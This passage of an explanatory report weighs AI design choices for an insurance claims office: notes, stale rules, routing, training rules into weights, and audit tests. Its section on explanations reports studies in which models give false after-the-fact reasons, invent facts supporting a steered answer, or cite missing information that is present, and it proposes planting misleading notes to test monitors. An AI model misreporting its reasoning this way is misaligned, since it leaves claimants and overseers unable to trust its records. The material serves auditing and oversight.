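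A repeated version of the experiment gives a better estimate of the damage. It used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved at least once in ten attempts. The model's average accuracy on these was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% with notes that had been updated once, and 38.5% after ten rounds of updates. The researchers found that the model grouped unrelated puzzles together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. A note in the office could lose its conditions in the same way if "storm claims have 60 days from March" became "claims have 60 days".

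More capable models' scores also fell from their peaks when they managed their own notes. GPT-5.5 started at 78%, peaked at 80% and ended at 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 started at 40%, peaked at 58% and ended at 48%, so its notes still helped overall. Zhang, Lin and colleagues recommend keeping the original records and summarising them only when there is a reason to, which is close to what Anti-Persistence does.

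### Stale notes and outdated instructions

A correct note becomes stale when the world changes and nobody removes it. Experience can make this worse by discouraging an agent from checking. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment, agents with records of earlier attempts looked things up less often, which saved time when the information hadn't changed, but they also skipped checks on the current task. In the last database task of one series, all 16 attempts without such records ran a trial query before submitting an answer, but none of the 16 with them did. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of the checking. A claims agent with notes on hundreds of old storm claims might similarly assume the 30-day limit without looking it up.

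New information can replace an old note or add to it, and software has to distinguish the two cases. A 60-day deadline replaces a 30-day one, but a new requirement for photographs applies alongside the existing one for receipts. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) proposes keeping the whole history and making this distinction when selecting what the model will see. In *Marginal Advantage Accumulation for Memory-Driven Agent Self-Evolution* (2026), a model edits the stored notes directly and can delete one by replacing it with empty text. The first approach suits the office better because it keeps the old rule on file for appeals. *REM* leaves the handling of stale and contradictory notes to later work.

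Instructions can also become outdated when the model improves. Raschka passes on advice to archive or rewrite old instruction files for coding agents, since detailed guidance written for an earlier model may constrain a newer one. This advice is practitioners' opinion and has not been measured, but the office can easily test it when it changes models by running past claims with and without its old working instructions. If accuracy is higher without them, it can drop the advice on how to work through a claim and keep the rules themselves.

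### When something changes during a task

Most tests of retrieval assume that the facts stay fixed while the model works. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tests what happens when they change. Its software takes a recorded success by an agent that works through the command line, finds an assumption it relied on, and changes the environment so that the assumption no longer holds. The task remains solvable, so a drop in success shows how well the agent adapts. The paper finds that noticing the change doesn't by itself explain which agents recover.

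*AdaExploreBench* (2026) hides the rules of an environment and then changes them, for example by reversing the direction of an effect. An agent has to decide when to retest its beliefs, and current agents still have limited ability to do this. The rule changes are simple and artificial, so the benchmark doesn't show how often agents would fail in ordinary work.

Within a task, an agent can at least keep its own notes current. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer and records facts, decisions and corrections in a separate notebook, where a new entry can replace an outdated one. The claims office has a simpler option, because it controls when its rules change. It can choose one version of the rulebook when it starts work on a claim and use it throughout, so the model never combines a deadline from one version with an exception from another.

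### Skills that a note can't supply

A model can read a new rule in a document and still be unable to apply it. Suppose the rule covers roof damage from wind but not from rot, and the model has to tell them apart in photographs. A precise definition will help only if the model can see the difference. ACE has a similar limit, since its playbook can contain only lessons that the model can draw from its attempts.

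In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment, notes helped much more in a simulated laboratory than on database tasks. The best notes-only version raised success from 15.6% to 53.2% in the laboratory, but only from 28.5% to 32.7% on the database tasks. This is possibly because a laboratory agent can use old records to find things, while a database agent still has to write a new query correctly. Reinforcement learning alone reached no more than 33.1% on the database tasks, so a missing skill may also be hard to train.

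To find out whether the model lacks a skill, the office can put the correct rule and a few worked examples in the prompt. If the model still fails on claims that clerks decide correctly from the same text, better search won't help. A calculator may be enough if the difficulty is arithmetic. Otherwise the office needs to train the model further, use a different model or give those claims to a clerk.

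### A new deadline in the claims office

On Monday morning, the office learns that the limit for storm claims has changed from 30 days to 60, effective immediately. Editing the rule takes a few minutes, but the checks take longer. The times below are estimates for Design A.

| Check | Time | Fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| A second person reads the new text and its start date | 20 minutes | A mistake in the rule |
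| Staff look for the old limit in other documents, notes and tools | 30 minutes | Conflicting instructions |
| The search runs on 2,000 recent storm claims | 7 minutes | A missing or outdated rule |
| Five clerks work out the correct result for 60 storm claims | 1 hour | None until the model decides them too |
| The model decides those 60 claims | 1 to 2 minutes | A rule that the model ignores or misreads |
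| The model decides 1,000 other past claims | 15 minutes | Unintended changes to other decisions |

The search test doesn't need the language model, so the office can run it on a full day's storm claims. It only has to check that each set of results includes the new version of the rule and any exceptions, and excludes the old version.

Most of the 60 test claims should be ones that arrived between day 31 and day 60, because the two limits give different results for those days. A few claims from days 60 and 61 would test the new boundary. If the model gets all 60 right, its true error rate on such claims could still be as high as about 5%. Lowering that bound to 1% would require about 300 claims without an error, which would take clerks 25 hours instead of five.

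These checks take about two and a quarter hours when run one after another, and about 190 storm claims would arrive in that time. The office can hold those claims until the checks are finished, so it doesn't have to decide any under the old rule. Clerks could then review 50 storm decisions a day for the first week, which would take about four hours a day. If they find a fault in the new text, the office can withdraw it within minutes and hold storm claims again while an editor corrects it.

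## Choosing a design and checking the choice

The claims office can choose between Design A and Design B for each operation in deciding a claim, such as reading the form or applying a deadline. Using one design for everything would either waste time writing out reasoning that nobody needs or lose reasoning that a claimant may later ask for.

### Five questions about each operation

1. **How often does it run?** Making an operation faster is worth the effort if it runs 100,000 times a day. If it runs 50 times a day, even a minute of reasoning each time costs little.
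2. **How often do its rules change?** If an update takes L days to release and the rules change every I days, the system is out of date for about L/I of the time. Design B takes about three and a half days to update, so it would be out of date half the time with weekly changes but only 1% of the time with yearly ones.
3. **What does an error cost, and who pays?** A wrong approval costs the office money. A wrong refusal harms a claimant, who may not know how to challenge it.
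4. **Can someone check the output without the reasoning?** Anyone can redo a sum. A decision that damage wasn't accidental is much harder to check without the grounds for it.
5. **Who must be able to audit it?** The office's engineers can examine activations, but a claimant or an appeal panel needs text.

If the answers conflict, the consequences of errors and the need for audits should usually outweigh speed. The office can often speed the system up later with better hardware, but it can't recreate a record it never made.

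| Pattern of answers | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The steps are exact and software can carry them out | A tool | It is fast and accurate, and its log shows what it did |
| It runs often, its rules are stable and the output is easy to check | Weights, with a direct answer | Many uses repay the cost of training |
| Its rules change faster than the office can retrain and test | Documents | An edit can take effect within hours |
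| Errors are costly and hard to check, or outsiders must audit it | Written reasoning, kept on file | Outsiders can read and challenge it |
| It runs rarely and the office has few examples | Documents and written reasoning | Training would cost more than it saved |
| Errors are costly and the written reasoning doesn't affect the answer | A person | The text would not show how the model decided |

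An operation can match two rows. Refusing a claim, for instance, can need both documents and written reasoning.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives similar advice for a pair of models that read a content policy and reason about whether a message breaks it. OpenAI recommends this design when policies change quickly, cases are subtle, labelled examples are scarce, or explanations matter more than speed. It also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, which supports training the policy into the weights for stable, high-volume work.

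### The claims office, one operation at a time

Suppose the office refuses about 20,000 of its 100,000 daily claims.

| Operation | Runs per day | Rule changes | Check without the reasoning | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the form | 100,000 | Rare | Compare the fields with the form | Weights |
| Adding up sums | 100,000 | None | Recalculate | A tool |
| Applying the rules | 100,000 | Weekly | Possible for dates, hard for judgements | Documents |
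| Refusing a claim | 20,000 | Weekly | Often hard | Written reasoning, kept on file |

Whether to use a thinking mode to read the form depends on the model. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* found that one model needed its thinking mode to read eye-chart symbols accurately, while another did as well without it. The office should therefore test its own model on its own forms.

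In the combined system, the model first writes out the form's main fields in about 40 tokens, and software adds up the amounts. The model then reads the current rules from a cached prompt and drafts three 20-token decisions at the same time. If all three approve the claim, the office pays it. Otherwise the model decides again without seeing the drafts, this time reasoning in writing, and the office issues that decision.

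The short route takes about 1.4 seconds. If 30% of claims need the longer route, which adds 16.5 seconds, the average is about 6.4 seconds.

| | Design A | Design B | Rules in the prompt, decision only | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per claim | 17.6 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 6.4 s |
| Time to put a new rule into use | 2¼ hours | 3½ days | 2¼ hours | 2¼ hours |
| Record of a refusal | Rules, reasoning and tool log | Claim and model version | Claim, rules and model version | Rules, reasoning and tool log |
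| Main weakness | Slow on easy claims | Out of date about half the time | No account of how the model applied the rules | Mistaken approvals on the short route |

The combined system is the best of the four for this office if the short route is accurate. If 1% of its 70,000 daily approvals were wrong, the office would pay 700 claims a day that it should have refused, and few of those claimants would complain.

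### Changing one assumption at a time

**If the rules change every day**, the office can still update its documents in time, but its clerks can't complete the planned reviews. The office planned to review 50 decisions a day for a week after each change. With daily changes, seven of these reviews would overlap, and clerks would need 29 hours a day to check 350 decisions. The office should therefore move deadlines and payment limits from documents into a tool, where automatic tests can check each new value in seconds. Only rules that need judgement would remain as text for the model to interpret.

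**If every decision must take less than a second**, the short route is too slow. It would take about 0.6 seconds if claimants typed the fields into an online form, because the model would no longer have to read them. Written refusals can't meet the limit, because the model writes only 50 tokens a second. Software could still refuse a late claim within a second, but refusals that need judgement would have to switch from written reasoning to a direct answer. An office that can influence the limit should ask for an exemption for those refusals.

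If the limit covers only the first response, the office can approve easy claims at once and tell other claimants that a decision will follow. ChatGPT has a looser version of this design. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, since October 2026 GPT-6 has been able to start answering while it is still thinking or using tools, then add what it finds. That suits a chat, but an office shouldn't announce a refusal it may reverse seconds later.

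A law might require the office to explain its decisions. If it covered only refusals, nothing would change. If it covered every decision and required the reasoning behind each one, the 70,000 quick approvals would also need written reasoning, and the average time would rise to about 17 seconds. If it required only the rule and the facts, a software tool may be enough. When software refuses a claim because it arrived on day 40 and rule 14 sets a 30-day limit, its log records the actual reason, so the office would benefit from moving as many exact rules as possible into software.

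### Routing easy cases to a direct answer

*HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on six models that let the user turn thinking on or off. In the simplest version, the model judged how hard each question was, chose a mode, and answered in that mode. The table shows the average accuracy of five of the models on maths, science and coding problems and, in brackets, the average number of tokens they wrote.

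| Model | Always thinking | Never thinking | Routed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.9% (16,400) | 42.4% (5,500) | 44.1% (14,300) |
| gpt-oss-20B | 36.4% (19,700) | 24.5% (800) | 29.2% (9,100) |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 51.5% (13,500) | 27.0% (915) | 39.2% (7,400) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.4% (3,200) | 63.7% (1,700) | 68.9% (2,700) |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 73.9% (8,900) | 72.3% (2,400) | 77.8% (7,400) |

Ning and colleagues conclude that routing preserves accuracy and saves a moderate number of tokens. This holds for Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, but routing lowered accuracy by seven points for gpt-oss and 12 for Seed-OSS. The models that did well without thinking still wrote thousands of tokens, so they were probably reasoning in the answer. The two that wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens lost much more accuracy, and they are the closer comparison for an office that wants a 20-token decision.

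The gains over constant thinking may also be overstated. *DART* (2026) warns that a model can hit a tight token limit before it finishes its answer, which makes constant thinking look worse than it is. This may have happened to Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 21.6% on one coding benchmark with thinking on and 35.9% with it off.

*DART* introduces the method that the office's three drafts imitate. The method accepts a quick answer when all the drafts agree and sends the question to written reasoning when they don't, allowing more tokens the more the drafts vary. But agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that has misread a rule can make the same mistake in every draft.

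Routing also saves less time than the models' average speeds imply. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) sent 500 hard maths questions to a fast model, Llama 3.1 405B, which passed some of them on to DeepSeek R1, a slower reasoning model. Llama took 12 seconds per question and R1 took 90. With half the questions never reaching R1, the average time should have fallen by 36%, but it fell by only 26% because the questions Llama passed on were harder than average and took R1 longer. If the office's harder claims needed 1,200 tokens of reasoning instead of 800, its average time would rise from 6.4 to 8.8 seconds.

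Zellinger and Thomson also simulated sending the hardest questions to a person who was always right. With Qwen3-235B, handing over the 7.5% of questions with the longest reasoning cut the error rate from 3% to 1%. The same rule didn't help with OpenAI's o3, so the office should check that long reasoning predicts errors in its own model before using reasoning length to decide which claims go to clerks.

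A router's settings can change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. The router raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Four months later, OpenAI removed it for free users and those on its cheapest paid plan. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat, while a source told WIRED that long waits had reduced daily use. The Decoder adds that reasoning models cost more to run. By the time of GPT-5.5, users who could choose their model could also turn automatic switching on or off, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*.

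The claims office would face similar pressure to send fewer claims to written reasoning. It should therefore require written reasoning for every refusal and leave only approvals to the router. OpenAI has routed by subject as well as difficulty. Nick Turley, its head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that the company was testing a system that could switch sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, one message at a time.

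### Training in the stable parts and keeping the text

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, trained Qwen3-32B to follow a business policy without the policy in its prompt. They replaced the policy with a short identifier and trained the model on paraphrases, questions and simulated cases, as well as 30,000 worked examples. The model still wrote out its reasoning, so only the rules had moved into the weights.

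On policies with simple conditions, the trained model completed 80% of tasks, compared with 82% for the original model with the policy in its prompt. When the conditions were nested three deep, the figures were 47% and 53%. These results come from single runs on artificial policies, but they suggest that training can nearly match a prompt when the rules are simple and stable.

When the researchers gave the trained model a replacement policy in the prompt, it completed only 5% of tasks, compared with 53% for the original model. It also scored 13 out of 100 on questions about the policy it had learned, compared with 76 for the original model, which was given the policy text. A model can therefore learn to apply a rule without being able to explain it reliably.

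The office could train the model to follow stable procedures, such as how to sort claims by type, but it should keep the written procedure as the authority. An auditor could use an identifier in the log to see which version of the text was meant to apply. The identifier wouldn't prove that the model's weights matched the text, so the office should regularly decide a sample of claims both with and without the text in the prompt and compare the decisions.

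Training could move useful notes into the weights in the same way. *Cortex* (2026) aims to train a model to keep the benefit of notes or past experience after they are removed from the prompt, without losing its other abilities. *Position* (2026), a paper on agents that keep learning, argues for storing new experience outside the model and training on it only occasionally. This should reduce forgetting, though the paper argues for the design rather than measuring its effect.

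Condensing notes before training on them can remove their exceptions, much as repeated rewriting did with GPT-5.4's notes. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) warns of the same problem when software merges many memories into a general lesson. A cautious office would train on a note only after it had stayed correct for six months, and would keep the original. Training four times a year would require four rounds of full testing, instead of 52 with weekly training.

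### Running a slower check on a sample

OpenAI combines fast and slow checks in its safety systems. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers pick out relevant content, and a reasoning model then compares it with a written policy. Sometimes the slower check runs in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait and OpenAI can still step in. In some recent launches, this kind of reasoning accounted for as much as 16% of total computing power.

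The office could use written reasoning to check a random 2% of its quick approvals, or 1,400 a day. This would take 6.4 hours of processing and increase the number of claims with written reasoning by less than 5%. If the two routes disagreed on 3% of the sample, clerks would need three and a half hours to settle the 42 claims. As with the tests after an update, a random sample would contain too few claims under a new rule, so the office should add several hundred of those.

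Because both routes use the same model, clerks should also decide a small number of claims without seeing either result.

### Why a later explanation is not a record

Under Design B, the model could refuse a claim in 20 tokens and explain the refusal only if the claimant complained. But the explanation would come from a new computation that takes the claim and the refusal and produces a likely justification. If the exchange is still open, the model may have access to stored vectors from the first computation, but nothing ensures that it reports what they contain.

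In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers planted a reason in a model's reasoning that made it omit an expected item from its answer, such as Einstein from a list of scientists. When they asked why, the model could give a false reason or a vague reply. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people similarly gave convincing reasons for choices after researchers had secretly switched the outcomes. The paper concludes that giving a plausible reason for a decision is different from identifying what caused it.

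Writing the reasoning first is better, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate record. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that probes could often predict a model's final answer from its activations before the model wrote any reasoning. When the researchers pushed those activations towards a wrong answer, the model's reasoning sometimes included made-up facts that supported that answer. The combined system should therefore keep the quick drafts out of the written route, and the office still has to test whether the reasoning affects the decision.

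A model's stated reason for rejecting an option can also be plainly wrong. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to choose between several candidates and say what was missing from one they had rejected. In about 32% of specific rejections, the profile already contained the information the model said was missing. Rastogi then added missing facts, with mixed effects on the models' choices. Even an irrelevant sentence had more effect when added to the profile the model had criticised than to one it had not mentioned.

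The office can run the same test on a refusal that cites a missing receipt. It should first check that the receipt is missing, then have the model decide two copies of the claim, one with a receipt added and one with an irrelevant document of similar length. If only the receipt changes the decision, the stated reason probably mattered. An explanation written after the decision can still be useful in a letter to the claimant, but a clerk should check it against the rules, and the file should show when the model wrote it.

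### Tests before the system goes live

The pass marks below are suggestions for this office.

| Test | Pass mark | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Run each operation on 1,000 past cases, using its chosen design and the most accurate alternative | Accuracy within one percentage point | The chosen design is too inaccurate |
| Have clerks check 300 quick approvals | No mistaken approvals | The error rate may be above 1% |
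| Change a limit in a copy of the rules and decide 60 claims that it affects | All 60 follow the edited text | The search missed the rule or the model ignored it |
| Ask someone who didn't build the system to reconstruct 30 refusals | The rule version, facts and calculations are on file for all 30 | The records are incomplete |
| Change a decisive fact in the reasoning for 100 refusals | Most decisions change | The written reasoning may have little effect |
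| Return to the previous version | Within 10 minutes | A faulty release would stay in use too long |

The office should also plant misleading notes from clerks in some claims and see whether a monitor can detect their influence. OpenAI has published monitorability tests that can help a buyer compare models, though they don't cover insurance claims. The system cards of several older models, including o3, now contain results from these tests.

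### Signs that should reopen the choice

**The quick and written routes disagree more often.** If they usually disagree on 3% of the 1,400 claims sampled each day, chance alone would produce more than 61 disagreements in a day less than once a year. A higher count could mean that the provider has changed the model, that a new type of claim has appeared, or that one route is missing a rule. Clerks should find out which route is wrong before anyone adjusts the router. Until they do, the office can send the affected types of claim to written reasoning.

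**Errors cluster after rule changes.** The office should record how recently the relevant rule changed for every error it finds. If rules less than a week old affect 2% of claims but account for 20 of the last 100 errors, those claims are going wrong at about 12 times the rate of the others. If the rule is in the model's weights, the office should move it to a document. If it is already in a document and the search finds it, the model may be applying an older rule from its training. A tool would then be safer for any part of the rule that software can calculate.

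**The reasoning gets shorter while accuracy stays the same.** This is easy to miss because the system also gets faster. Suppose the typical length of the reasoning falls from 800 tokens to 500. The claims may have become easier, so the office should first run the new version on the same 1,000 past claims as before. If the reasoning is shorter there too, the model may have dropped unnecessary words, or it may be doing more of its reasoning in its activations. OpenAI notes that limiting the length of reasoning during training gives models an incentive to reason less.

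To tell these apart, the office can repeat the tests that alter the reasoning and plant misleading notes. If the results are as good as before, the office can keep the shorter, faster reasoning. If they are worse, the text on file is no longer good evidence of how the model decides, and clerks should take over the refusals until the office finds a model that passes.
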